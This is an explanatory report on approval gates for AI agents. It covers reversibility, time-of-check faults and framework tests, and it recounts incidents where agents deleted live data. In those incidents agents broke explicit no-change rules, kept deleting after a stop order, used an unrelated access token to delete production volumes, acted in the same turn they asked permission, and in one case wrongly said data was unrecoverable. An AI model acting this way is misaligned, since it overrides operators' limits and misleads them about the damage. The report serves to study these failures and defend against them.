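# Human approval and irreversible actions by AI agents: what an approval gate can guarantee

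## What is an approval gate, and what makes an effect irreversible?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending a message or changing a database, and other software carries them out. An approval gate is a point in the agent's run where a specified action must wait for a person to approve or reject it. Operators put gates before payments, deletions, messages to outsiders and code releases so that a person can catch a mistake before the action happens. Approval gates are common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) counts 15 production systems, 5 academic papers and 4 plugins that include at least one. Most of the production systems request approval for single commands or calls. For example, the coding agent Claude Code requests approval for shell commands, and ChatGPT Actions does so for calls to outside services.

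How much a gate protects depends on when the action behind it takes effect, and on what anyone can do about it afterwards.

### The agent loop and the place of the gate

Suppose an AI agent handles customer support for an online shop. A customer writes that an order arrived broken. The agent reads the order's record, which is at version 7 (the database raises the number with every change), and proposes a $480 refund. It also plans to email the customer about the refund. The shop requires a supervisor's approval for refunds of this size, and the supervisor takes 90 seconds to answer.

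Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only emits a structured request, which names a tool and gives its arguments. In this case, the request names the refund tool and gives the order number and the amount. The surrounding application reads the request, runs the operation and puts the result back into the conversation, where the model reads it and either requests another operation or finishes. Developers often build this loop on a framework, a library that manages the run for them. One response from the model can contain several requests, so the refund and the email may arrive together. Some tools, such as web search, instead run on the model provider's own servers, and the application usually learns of those calls only once they are complete.

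An approval gate sits between an agent's request to use a tool and the tool's execution. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes four steps. The run records an interruption instead of executing the tool. It returns the pending items and a saved state to the application. The application approves or rejects each item, and the same run resumes from the saved state. A model can still request a refund, for example, but no money moves unless the application approves the request.

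Software usually pauses an agent by saving its state rather than keeping the program in memory. LangGraph, an agent framework from the company LangChain, writes the run's state to storage, waits indefinitely for a person's answer, and then passes it to the step that requested it. That step restarts from its beginning, so any code before the request runs a second time. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* distinguishes three places for the pause. A request from an external tool server typically waits for minutes, a task in a stored workflow can wait for months or years, and a call inside code written by the model waits until a configured expiry time. In the last case, the software records the pending method and its arguments before the tool runs.

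The supervisor therefore judges a stored description of a future action. That description stays the same, even though the order, the customer's situation and the rest of the shop can change in the meantime.

### Effects and commit points

An effect is a change, or a disclosure of information, that an agent's action causes outside its own working memory. When an agent issues a refund and sends an email, the payment and the delivered message are effects, but its reasoning about the refund and an email draft that stays inside the run are not. *Cordon* (2026), a transaction system for agents, makes a similar distinction between local changes, which the system can roll back inside a transaction, and actions whose completion makes information or behaviour visible to the outside. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, lists payments, sent messages, deleted files and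 records in external systems, and says they are hard to undo because the agent does not own them.

Every effect has a commit point, which *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) defines as the last moment at which the system can still withhold the effect. By the practical test in *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), an action has passed its commit point when the tool can no longer revoke it by itself. An email's commit point is the handover for delivery, and a card payment's is the capture request, which takes the money. Composing the email or submitting a refund to an approval gate comes earlier and counts as preparation.

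A supervisor can stop a refund only by rejecting it before the commit point. Even one second later, the payment has already been made. The approval screen can look identical in both cases, so a test of an approval gate has to observe when the effect occurs as well as whether the question appeared.

### Three degrees of reversibility

Long before there were AI agents, *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) divided the actions of database systems into three kinds, according to whether they must or can be undone. Unprotected actions, such as writes to a temporary file, do not need to be undone. Protected actions are ordinary database updates, which the system must be able to undo if a transaction fails. Real actions cannot be undone, and Gray's examples were operations on cash dispensers and airplane wings. To correct errors in finished transactions, Gray borrowed a practice from accountants,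 who leave the wrong entry in the books and add a second one to correct it. Gray called this correction a compensating transaction. For example, an employer that has underpaid someone makes a further payment.

The effects of agents fall into a similar order:

- A **reversible** effect is one that a later action can undo exactly. The support agent edits a draft reply, someone restores the earlier text, and nothing remains of the edit.
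- A **compensable** effect has happened for good, but a later action can offset its consequences. If the shop charges a card by mistake, a refund does not erase the charge. The customer's statement shows both entries, and the customer has the money back.
- An **irreversible** effect is one that no later action available to the operator can undo. The shop can delete its own copy of a delivered email, and the customer will still have read it.

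The phrase "available to the operator" matters in the running case because the shop can refund a mistaken charge itself, but may need the customer's cooperation to recover a mistaken refund from the customer's account. The 480-dollar refund could therefore be harder to reverse than the original charge, even though both are card payments of the same size.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) formally defines reversible, compensable and irreversible actions. An action *a* is reversible if it has an inverse *a*⁻¹ such that exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id, meaning that doing the action and then its inverse has the same result as doing nothing. An action is compensable if it has no exact inverse but some follow-up leaves the world in a state that is acceptable under the user's current instructions. It is irreversible if no such follow-up exists or its cost is prohibitive. A more capable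 model therefore does not make an effect that has already happened easier to undo or compensate for. Only a change in the tools does, such as a payment service adding a way to cancel.

The classification depends on what counts as "acceptable", and the literature disagrees even about sent emails. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. *Task-State Governance* (2026) treats a cancellation message after an erroneous notification the same way. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classes any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Which classification fits depends on what the email contains. A second email repairs most of the damage if the support agent quoted the wrong amount, but it can't take back another customer's home address. A gate that sorts actions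 by tool name treats both emails the same, so the stricter classification is safer for such a gate.

Waghmare and Sufi use five classes, and attach a suggested policy to each:

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing outside has changed | Act |
| Restorable | A full record of the prior state, authority to write it back, and no outside observer | Act, then notify |
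| Compensable | A known further action with a bounded cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | No recall or compensation exists | Never act autonomously |

They applied the scheme to 536 tools on 20 servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. In their draft labels, 203 tools have some effect, and 115 of those have an irreversible effect. One of the two authors, with AI assistance, then rated a sample of 148 tools. Only 75 of the ratings matched the draft labels, and 67 were higher. With a single assisted reviewer, the comparison can't establish which labels are right. The differences came partly from assumptions about whether outsiders would see a change and who could carry out the recovery, which are not properties of the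 tool.

### The same command in different places and at different times

If an agent deletes a folder of invoices, an administrator can restore it as long as the storage service keeps backups. Without backups, the same command deletes the folder permanently. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) graded the actions of agents in a simulated office and counted file deletion as irreversible because the simulated cloud drive has no restore operation.

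Backups also expire. If they are kept for thirty days, a deletion that nobody notices in that time becomes irreversible without any further action. Finance has similar but shorter windows. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades a trade within its cancellation window as partially reversible, and the release of a wire transfer as irreversible.

Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration. A full record of the prior state must exist. The party responsible for the action must already have the authority to restore that state without another person's help. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log may satisfy the first requirement but not the other two.

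Their experiments showed that whether an action can be undone depends on details few operators would guess. After they closed and restored browser tabs, unsaved text in a plain text box came back in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and unsaved text in a rich-text editor came back in none of the three. In another test, an agent edited a file and a later writer then changed a separate paragraph. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file removed both changes in all four test files. So restoring an intact backup can be harmless a minute after a mistake but destroy later work if done the next day.

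Many agent systems have no undo to lose. *Always-On Agents* coded 435 works and found a rollback mechanism of any kind in 27.

### Time of check to time of use

An approval, like a backup, can become out of date. Computer security has long called the underlying fault time of check to time of use (TOCTOU). MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes it as a program checking a resource before using it when the resource can change in between and invalidate the result of the check.

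*Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) gives the classic example. A program on a Unix computer runs with full administrator rights and has to save data for an ordinary user. To avoid giving the user those rights, the program first checks with the operating system whether the user may write to the file with a given name. If so, it opens the file with that name. But if someone has made the name point to the system's password file since the check, the program opens the password file with full rights, even though it checked the user's permission for a different file.

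Both operations worked as designed. The mistake was to assume that the file name referred to the same file both times. Unix looks up a file name again each time a program uses it. A file descriptor, the handle a program receives when it opens a file, stays tied to that file whatever happens to the name. Bishop and Dilger show that two operations through the same descriptor do not have this flaw.

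They identify two conditions for the fault. There must be an interval between the check and the use, and the environment must allow someone to alter the thing being checked during that interval. An approval gate deliberately creates an interval between the supervisor's decision, which is the check, and the refund, which is the use. When a program cannot combine the check and the use into one step, MITRE advises keeping the time between them short. With an approval gate, how short it can be depends on how quickly the person decides. Ninety seconds is a long time to leave a shared order record open to changes, and some of Cloudflare's workflows can wait for months.

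A colleague working on the same order can make the alteration, so no attacker is needed. Santos-Grueiro applies the term to agents. An agent that commits after someone has withdrawn the approval, or rewritten the script it covered, is relying on a check that no longer holds. LangChain advises developers to re-read external facts such as price, inventory and policy after a long pause, before the action that depends on them.

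### Before the question, during the wait, after the answer

In the refund case, the supervisor answers 90 seconds after the agent asks. An effect may commit before the request, during the wait, or after the answer, and the supervisor can prevent only the effects that have not committed by the time they answer.

An agent can cause effects before it asks for approval. Suppose the shop has a gate on the refund tool but not on the email tool. The agent emails the customer that $480 is on the way, then asks for permission to issue the refund. The supervisor can still refuse, but the customer already has a written promise.

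An effect can also occur while the supervisor is deciding. The model requests the refund and the email in one response, and the framework holds the refund but sends the email on a parallel branch. Khan calls this a sibling leak and found it in five widely used frameworks. Because the run is marked as paused, the supervisor has no reason to suspect that part of it is still running.

An effect should happen only after the supervisor answers, but things can go wrong then too. While the supervisor was deciding, a colleague may have refunded the same order and moved its record to version 8, so the approval was based on outdated facts from version 7. The software may execute a call with a different amount or account from the one shown on the screen. Or the payment service's reply may get lost, so the software tries again and the customer is paid twice, receiving 960 dollars. In each case the approval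 is genuine and will appear in the log next to the payment.

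## How do effects happen before anyone is asked?

An approval gate can't stop an effect that happens before the agent reaches the gate. In the refund case, that effect was an email promising a customer $480. Between July 2025 and October 2026, news outlets blamed AI agents for five much larger losses: two company databases, a researcher's email, a developer's project files and a season of Swedish television. The broadcaster later attributed the television loss to human error. In the other four cases, the agent reportedly had instructions that ruled out the deletion, but no software enforced them.

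Most of the evidence comes from public posts by the people who lost the data. Some of them also asked the agent to explain what it did and published its answer. These answers are weak evidence because the model writes them afterwards from the text in its conversation, with no separate record of why it acted.

### Rules that existed only in the prompt

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes and runs applications. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). SFist (2025) quotes another of his rules, to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". He also declared what Fortune (2025) calls a "code and action freeze". During the freeze, the agent deleted the live database,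 which held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

Lemkin learned of the deletion only after the records were gone, so he had no chance to intervene beforehand. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* reproduces his post of 18 July, in which he wrote that the deletion happened at the end of the previous day's work.

The agent then told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data, which was wrong. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that covers database changes. According to Vanlightly, Lemkin ran the rollback anyway and got the data back, though *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that he could restore.

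Dhaka Stream reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and wrote that it "should never be possible". At many companies, a freeze is a setting in the release system that rejects all changes until someone lifts it, but Lemkin's freeze was an instruction to the agent, which still had working access to the database.

A rule in a prompt and an enforced gate act at different points in the agent loop. The model reads the rule as part of its conversation, and the rule makes some requests less likely. If the model requests a deletion anyway, the application executes the request like any other. An enforced gate is part of the application, so a deletion request waits there for approval whether or not the model followed its instructions.

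Even a small failure rate adds up over a long run. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking a rule each time the rule applies, and each breach is independent of the others, the chance of at least one breach in *n* actions is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 10% for 100 actions and 63% for 1,000. With an enforced gate, a higher failure rate means that a person has to refuse more requests, but it doesn't mean that more data is lost, as long as the agent has no other way to delete it.

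The same kind of rule failed for Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, in February 2026. She was using OpenClaw, an agent that ran on her Mac mini and took instructions by chat. According to TechBriefly (2026), it had worked well for weeks on a test inbox. Yue then connected it to her larger main inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it deleted more than 200 emails.

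Unlike Lemkin, Yue saw the deletion while it was happening. Willison (2026) describes her screenshot of the chat, in which the agent reports the commands it is running. One was to trash everything in the inbox older than 15 February except messages on a list to keep. At 6:00 PM Yue asked what was going on. Krebs on Security (2026) recounts that she then ordered the agent by instant message to stop, but the deletions continued. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote, and she ran to the computer to stop it. She did not mention in her post whether she recovered the emails. The command's wording suggests that they went to a trash folder, where mail services often keep messages for a time.

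A stop order sent by chat, like a rule in the prompt, is only text for the model to read, and the model can keep requesting deletions after reading it. The model also doesn't read the order until the application next passes it new input, and a command that is already running continues in the meantime. To stop an agent reliably, a person needs a control that acts on the program itself, such as one that ends the process or withdraws the agent's access to the mailbox, and the one Yue had was in another room.

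In *Meta AI Safety Director's OpenClaw Agent Deletes Her Entire Inbox on Camera*, Samer attributes the failure to context compaction. When a conversation becomes too long for the model to read at once, the software replaces older parts with a summary, and Samer writes that the summary left out Yue's instruction to ask first. That would explain why a small test inbox caused no trouble. But Samer also says the incident was a live-stream demonstration, which fits badly with Yue's account of running from her phone to her computer, so the explanation remains an allegation. In any case, compaction can remove a rule that exists only in the conversation, but not one that the application enforces.

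### A deletion that the service accepted without asking

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss of its database in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which he posted on 25 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Crane dates the deletion to "yesterday afternoon", so it probably happened on 24 April. Summaries of his account by bubbles.town and Particle.news, in *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, give this sequence:

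1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it met a credential that did not match.
2. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway.
3. It searched local files for a way to do so and found an access token in a file unrelated to the task.
4. It sent Railway a single deletion request. The request finished in nine seconds and removed the production database together with its recent backups.

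Accounts differ on how the agent got access to production. According to bubbles.town, someone had created the token to add and remove custom web domains, but it could also delete volumes. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* likewise reports that the company had not realised what the token allowed. The Freedom of the Press Foundation writes instead that the developer gave the model access to the production environment. The accounts that describe the token in detail support the view that the access was accidental. In both versions, the agent could read a working credential and use it without asking.

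The credential search was also the last point at which a person could realistically have intervened. Reading a file changes nothing, so a gate that covers only changes would have allowed the search. But after the search, an agent working on a test system could delete the company's live data.

According to the AI Incident Database, Railway's API had no confirmation prompt, did not require the caller to type anything to confirm, and did not check whether the request came from a task in staging. A confirmation step would have helped only if the agent could not complete it alone. Many websites make users type a database's name before deleting it, which slows down a careless person, but an agent can type the name too. To have an approval gate at this point, Railway would have needed to hold the request until a person approved it through an account or device that the agent could not use.

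Crane asked the agent for an explanation and shared its answer. The agent admitted that it had guessed instead of checking and had broken explicit rules against destructive actions. The Verge recommends taking such details "with a grain of salt" because some of them come from the chatbot. Even without the admission, the deletion shows that Railway did not enforce the rules Crane describes, because it had no information about them and checked only the token.

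PocketOS first had to fall back on a three-month-old backup, so HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* puts the loss at an estimated three months of data. Railway later restored the missing data from disaster backups at another site, as Particle.news reports in *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*, and has since added a delay to deletions. In Waghmare and Sufi's classification, the deletion was hard to recover from because PocketOS needed another company's help to restore the data.

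### A cleanup script that reached live files

A developer named Craig reported in September 2026 that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a working project in 103 seconds. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал»* ("I broke something"), gives the most detailed reconstruction and notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. Craig's original Reddit post is no longer available.

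The project was software for analysing historical data on stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), Craig had asked the agent to copy the files it needed, make repairs in the copies, test them and leave the original alone. The first ten of the eleven jobs went well. In the last, the agent had to rebuild the "mirror", the copy in which it tested its repairs.

An existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a new script to delete the old mirror. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another location on the disk. The new script treated them as folders, followed them into the live project and deleted files there. It logged 55,550 deleted files. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, as intended, and Craig identified the other 48,218 as live files.

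This deletion differs from the others because removing the old mirror was part of the job. An approval prompt showing only the command to run the cleanup script would have looked routine, and Craig might well have approved it. To recognize the danger, he would have needed to see which files the script would affect. Antipov mentions no approval prompt for the script. He does mention Claude Code's sandbox, which limits the files that commands can touch but does not run on Windows without an additional Linux layer.

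The agent sent a message only after the script had finished: "Craig, stop and read this. I broke something." The script deleted an average of about 540 files a second, so stopping it after ten seconds would still have meant losing more than 5,000 files. In the 90 seconds that the supervisor in the refund case needs to answer, it would have completed almost nine-tenths of its deletions. Watching an agent and interrupting it when something goes wrong can work for slow actions, but it cannot replace an approval gate before fast ones.

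The script also damaged the project's local history in Git, the system that records earlier versions of files. InternetUA reports that Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the contents needed to restore them. Craig acknowledged that he had no up-to-date copy on a remote server. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the file history as unrecoverable.

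### The disputed loss of a television series

On 14 October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that an AI agent had erased the finished edit of the reality series *The Challenge Sverige*. The production company, Mastiff, had reportedly given the agent access to its server. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but did not know of any AI involvement. Media abroad soon repeated the claim, including Tom's Hardware in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

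TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, at first told Aftonbladet that the cause was still unclear and that the main problem was a failed backup. Gil (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* that TV4 then investigated and attributed the loss to "the human factor" at the production company and "not AI". Priestley (2026) repeats the denial in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. The raw footage survived, so the team can re-edit the series, but the premiere moved from 22 November to 2027.

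TV4 commissioned the series and the error happened at its supplier, so its finding is not independent. It is still better evidence than an anonymous claim, and no named witness has contradicted it. The incident therefore can't count as a failure of human approval over an agent. If TV4 is right, a person deleted the files, so a gate on AI agents would have made no difference. A working backup would have saved the edit whether a person or an agent had deleted it.

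### Which deletions an enforced gate would have stopped

The four agent cases have overlapping causes. PocketOS, for example, had both written rules against destructive actions and a hosting service with no gate. The table lists the main causes and the gate that would have applied to each deletion.

| Case | Main cause | Where the gate would have to be | Would it have stopped the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
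| Replit | The gate was only a sentence in the prompt | Before any change to the live database | Yes |
| OpenClaw | The gate was only a sentence in the prompt, and the stop order came too late | Before the mail tool deletes anything | Yes |
| PocketOS | No gate existed at the hosting service | At Railway, with approval from outside the agent's reach | Probably, if the person could see that the volume held live data |
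| Claude Code | Nothing classed the cleanup as dangerous | Before the script runs, with a list of the files it would reach | Only if the person saw the live files in the list |
| Television edit | Human error, according to TV4 | None on an agent | No, on TV4's account |

An approval gate would most clearly have helped in the Replit and OpenClaw cases, because Lemkin and Yue had said in advance that they wanted to decide, and a gate would have let them do so before the first deletion. The PocketOS case is less certain. The agent was working in staging, and a person who assumed that the volume also belonged to staging might have approved the request. In the Claude Code case, a yes-or-no prompt would probably have failed, because the person would have shared the agent's mistaken belief about what the script would delete.

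Where the gate sits matters as much as whether it exists. The PocketOS agent sent its deletion as a web request from the command line. A gate in the coding tool would have caught it only if the gate covered web requests as well as obvious deletion commands. A gate at Railway would have covered every path to the volume, including requests made with tokens that nobody remembered creating. Security engineers use the term "complete mediation" for a design in which every path to an effect passes through the gate.

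Another developer, Grigorev, set up such a gate for himself after Claude Code deleted his production setup, including a database with 2.5 years of records and the snapshots he had relied on as backups. Amazon's support staff helped restore the data within about a day, according to Tom's Hardware. The agent had been running Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure. Grigorev no longer lets the agent run it. He reads each plan the agent presents and carries out destructive actions himself.

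These incidents show that rules in a prompt can fail even after a long good record, such as OpenClaw's weeks on a test inbox. An operator who can't tolerate a single breach therefore needs something stronger than an instruction. The incidents don't show how often such rules fail, because they became news only when data disappeared, and users have nothing to report when an agent asks first and waits.

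### Asking and acting in the same turn

An agent can also ask for approval as required but act before anyone answers. A user of the code editor Antigravity described a case on Google's developer forum, in *Agent EXECUTING TOOL CALLS within the same turn as permission requests*. The agent, running Gemini 3.1 Pro, proposed a change to a code file and wrote "Shall I proceed?" It requested the edit in the same turn, and the editor carried it out while the user was still reading the proposal. According to the user, the model's visible reasoning contained the words "Awaiting User Confirmation".

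According to the agent's later account, it had sent its explanation and its action together, and the system executes tool calls as soon as the model generates them. This is one user's report, and the account comes from the agent. But it fits how tool use works, because a response can contain both a question for the user and a tool request, and the application executes the request without waiting for the answer unless a developer has added a gate.

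In the refund case, the order of events would be:

1. The model writes "Shall I refund $480?" and adds a request to the refund tool in the same response.
2. The application displays the question and executes the request.
3. The supervisor reads the question after the money has left.
4. The supervisor answers no, and the model receives that answer as the next message in the conversation.

If the supervisor answers yes, the fault may stay hidden. The screen shows a question, an approval and a completed refund, just as it would if the gate worked. Only the timestamps show that the refund came before the approval. To test for this fault, a developer should answer no, or not answer at all, and check whether the refund goes through anyway.

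The user asked Google to make the editor either stop the model's output whenever a tool call is waiting, or end the turn before any tool runs whenever the agent is awaiting confirmation. Stopping at the tool call is more dependable because a tool call is a structured request, which the editor can recognise with certainty. To detect that the agent is awaiting confirmation, the editor might have to interpret the model's wording, and it could miss a question phrased unexpectedly. A developer can also make the question itself a structured request. The application then knows that an approval is pending, but it must still hold any other actions that arrive in the same response.

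The same ordering does more harm when the effect is harder to undo than a code edit. For example, the agent asks "Shall I send this?" but the tool delivers the email before anyone answers.

### Requests that disclose information when they are sent

Some tool calls have an effect even though they don't change any records. Suppose the support agent checks the customer's delivery with an outside courier before it proposes the refund. Developers usually call such a lookup read-only, and many would let it run without approval. But the agent has to send the courier the customer's name, address and order number, perhaps with a note that the goods arrived broken. The courier then has that information, whatever the supervisor later decides about the refund.

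The commit point of this disclosure is the moment the request leaves the shop's systems. Deleting the reply does not undo it, because the request itself contained the information. "Read-only" means that the request does not change the courier's records. To protect the customer, an operator also needs to know what the request contains and who receives it. A search tool that is harmless when the agent looks up a postcode format can disclose private facts when the agent looks up a customer's medical complaint.

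Speculative tool calls make such disclosures harder to control. A model may need several seconds to choose its next action, and an outside service may need several more to respond. To save time, a system can guess the next call and send it while the model is still choosing. If the model then requests that call, the result is already available. If it requests something else, the system discards the result, but the outside service has already received the request.

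*Ghost Tool Calls* (2026) addresses this problem under the name "issue-time privacy", or privacy at the moment a call goes out. It cites the Spectre attacks on computer processors, which exploited a similar shortcut. A processor predicts which instructions it will need and executes them early. If the prediction is wrong, it cancels the results, but traces remain in its fast memory, and the attacks recovered secrets from those traces. When an agent makes a call, the receiving service gets the whole request and can store it, so it doesn't need to reconstruct anything.

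Saving time can increase disclosure when a system guesses an agent's next request and sends it early. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, and the system sends one guess at each step and is right 70% of the time. It then sends 6 requests that the agent never chose. If the system sends three different guesses at each step, one of them may be right 90% of the time, so the agent waits less often. But the system now sends 60 requests, including 42 that the agent never chose. If those requests contain customer data, the faster design discloses seven times as much data unnecessarily.

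An ordinary approval gate may miss speculative calls because it checks a tool call only when the model requests one, and the surrounding system sends these calls before the model has chosen anything. The agent's conversation may not record a discarded call, so a person who reviews it later would find no sign of the disclosure. To cover speculative calls, the gate has to check every request that leaves the operator's systems, whichever component created it.

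Asking a person about each guess would make guessing pointless, since a 90-second wait for approval is far longer than the time the guess could save. Operators can instead restrict speculation by a fixed rule. The shop could allow early lookups in its own order database, where the request stays inside the company, and hold calls to the courier until the model has actually requested them and any required approval has arrived. *Ghost Tool Calls* also cites 1998 work on private information retrieval, a family of methods for fetching a database entry without revealing to the database's operator which entry it was. The operator has to support these methods, so the shop could not apply them on its own to an ordinary courier's tracking service.

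## Does pausing for approval stop the rest of the run?

In many agent frameworks, a pause for approval stops only the branch of the run that asked for it. Actions in parallel branches can still take effect during the wait, which is called the sibling leak. Khan tested six frameworks in July 2026 and found the leak in all five that had an approval gate before tool calls.

Related faults appear when a run resumes after the answer, when someone cancels it and when it exceeds a time limit.

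### Four rules for a stop

Khan sets out what operators expect from these controls as four rules:

1. **Approval.** No gated effect of the run happens between the pause and the decision.
2. **Rejection.** An effect that the person rejects never happens.
3. **Resumption.** Each intended effect happens at most once, even if the software repeats a step when the run continues.
4. **Cancellation and timeout.** Once the software has reported that the run stopped, no further effect of the run happens.

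No framework formally specifies these rules. Khan infers them from the controls' names and documentation. LangChain, for example, writes that interrupts let a developer "pause graph execution at specific points", and the graph is the whole workflow. Khan found no documentation warning that parallel effects continue during a pause. He claims only that the frameworks do less than their descriptions suggest, and leaves their maintainers to decide which gaps are bugs.

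He built small test workflows from ordinary functions, without a language model, so the results describe how the frameworks schedule work, and a more capable model would not change them. Each effect was a log entry written at the action's commit point, so the log recorded when and how often the effect happened. He decided what would count as a violation before running each test.

### An email that leaves during the pause

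Khan's sibling leak would unfold like this in the refund case:

1. The model requests the refund and the email in one response.
2. The framework starts both as parallel branches of the same step.
3. The refund branch reaches its approval gate and pauses.
4. The email branch has no gate of its own, so it continues and hands the message over for delivery.
5. The framework reports the run as paused, and the application shows the supervisor the question.
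6. The supervisor rejects the refund. No money moves, but the customer has already received the promise.

A faster supervisor would not prevent these leaks, because in every one Khan recorded, the effect was complete before the framework returned control to a program that could deliver an answer. He varied the length of the pause from zero to two seconds, and the effect happened during the pause in all 20 repetitions at each setting. In another test, a real web request reached a local server 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection.

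To check that he had not simply built unlucky examples, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows and ran them in LangGraph. Each had three to eight steps, one approval gate and one to three effects. The outcome depended entirely on where an effect stood in relation to the gate:

| Position of the effect | Happened during the pause |
|---|---|
| On a parallel branch, in the same step as the gate | 577 of 577 |
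| On a parallel branch, in a later step | 0 of 331 |
| After the gate, on the gate's own branch | 0 of 363 |

LangGraph finishes the step in which the pause occurs and then starts nothing new, so the only actions that can still run while approval is pending are those in the same step as the gate. An action placed after the gate on the same branch always waits, so a developer can keep the email from being sent before approval by placing it there.

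In the failure shown in the table, LangGraph held the call that was waiting for approval but executed a neighbouring call, the email, which an operator would have expected the pause to cover. A separate gate on the email would have held it too. LangChain describes workflows in which several parallel branches each wait for an answer, and the application can answer them all at once.

When one step needs several approvals, an approved action can fail to run. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested Google's Agent Development Kit with two order cancellations that both needed approval. When the application sent both approvals in one reply, the framework carried out only one cancellation, in all three tasks and with each of three models. It carried out both when the application sent the approvals separately.

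A rejection can also fail to stop the protected action when there is no parallel branch. Deng and colleagues replayed 59 public workflows for the automation tool n8n, once with an approval and once with a rejection. Four carried out the protected action after the rejection. Three never checked the person's answer, so they sent a customer a response, queued a video for production and published a social media post either way. The fourth took its rejection branch, which recorded the status as "Approved". All four contained an approval step, so an audit that checked only for that step would have passed them.

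### Steps that run twice after the answer

LangGraph restarts a paused step from the beginning when it resumes, so anything the step did before asking for approval can happen twice. Suppose the shop's developer wrote one step that emails the customer and then asks the supervisor about the refund. When the supervisor approves, the step restarts and the customer gets the same email again. If the step had charged a card before asking, the restart would charge it a second time.

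Khan reproduced this repetition of completed work in LangGraph's Python original and its JavaScript port. LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK passed the same test because they keep completed work when they save the paused run. The repetition is therefore a design choice, and LangGraph's documentation describes it.

In a LangChain forum thread, *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a user describes work that must run exactly once before a person checks it. Code that comes before the pause in the same step runs again on resume, so the remedy is to put the work in one step and the question in the next. The user finds this awkward and calls it "ceremony forced by the runtime". The user also found an internal marker that shows when a step is resuming, but the marker also changes during automatic retries, so code that relied on it could mistake a retry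 for an answer.

Resuming can also lose approved work. Khan's four rules only forbid effects, so a gate that never released a refund would satisfy all of them. Deng and colleagues therefore tested whether approved actions get done. In CrewAI 1.15.37, 336 of 672 approved actions never ran after the workflow resumed, although the software had recorded the approval. A supervisor could therefore see a refund marked as approved in the log when the customer had not received it. All 672 rejected actions stayed blocked. The failure occurred because the scheduler no longer had a record that the approved step was still due. When the researchers restored that record, all 672 approved actions ran.

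### Effects after a cancellation or a timeout

Many tools run in a worker thread, a separate line of execution inside the program. Python and the frameworks built on it have no safe way to stop such a thread from outside. If someone cancels the run while a thread is preparing the refund, the framework stops waiting for the thread and reports the run as cancelled, but the thread keeps running and sends the refund.

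Whether a tool stops when the run is cancelled depends on how the developer wrote it. Asynchronous Python code gives up control whenever it waits for something, and the program can cancel it at those points. An asynchronous refund tool can therefore stop cleanly, while a synchronous version of the same tool can still pay out after cancellation. The operator cannot tell which version is running. In Node, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, even the asynchronous version continued after LangGraph.js had acknowledged the cancellation.

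A timeout can fail in the same way as a pause for approval. For example, a program waits 30 seconds for the refund tool, reports a timeout and moves on, but the refund goes through after 35 seconds. An agent that treats the timeout as a failure may then issue the refund again.

Khan's results for the six frameworks were:

| Framework | Parallel effect during the pause | Effect repeated on resumption | Effect after cancellation | Effect after a timeout |
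|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes in a worker thread, no in asynchronous code | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes in a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes in a worker thread, no in asynchronous code | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes in a worker thread, no in asynchronous code | No |
| CrewAI | No gate to test, according to Khan | Not tested | Yes | The effect happens, and only then does the caller learn of the timeout |

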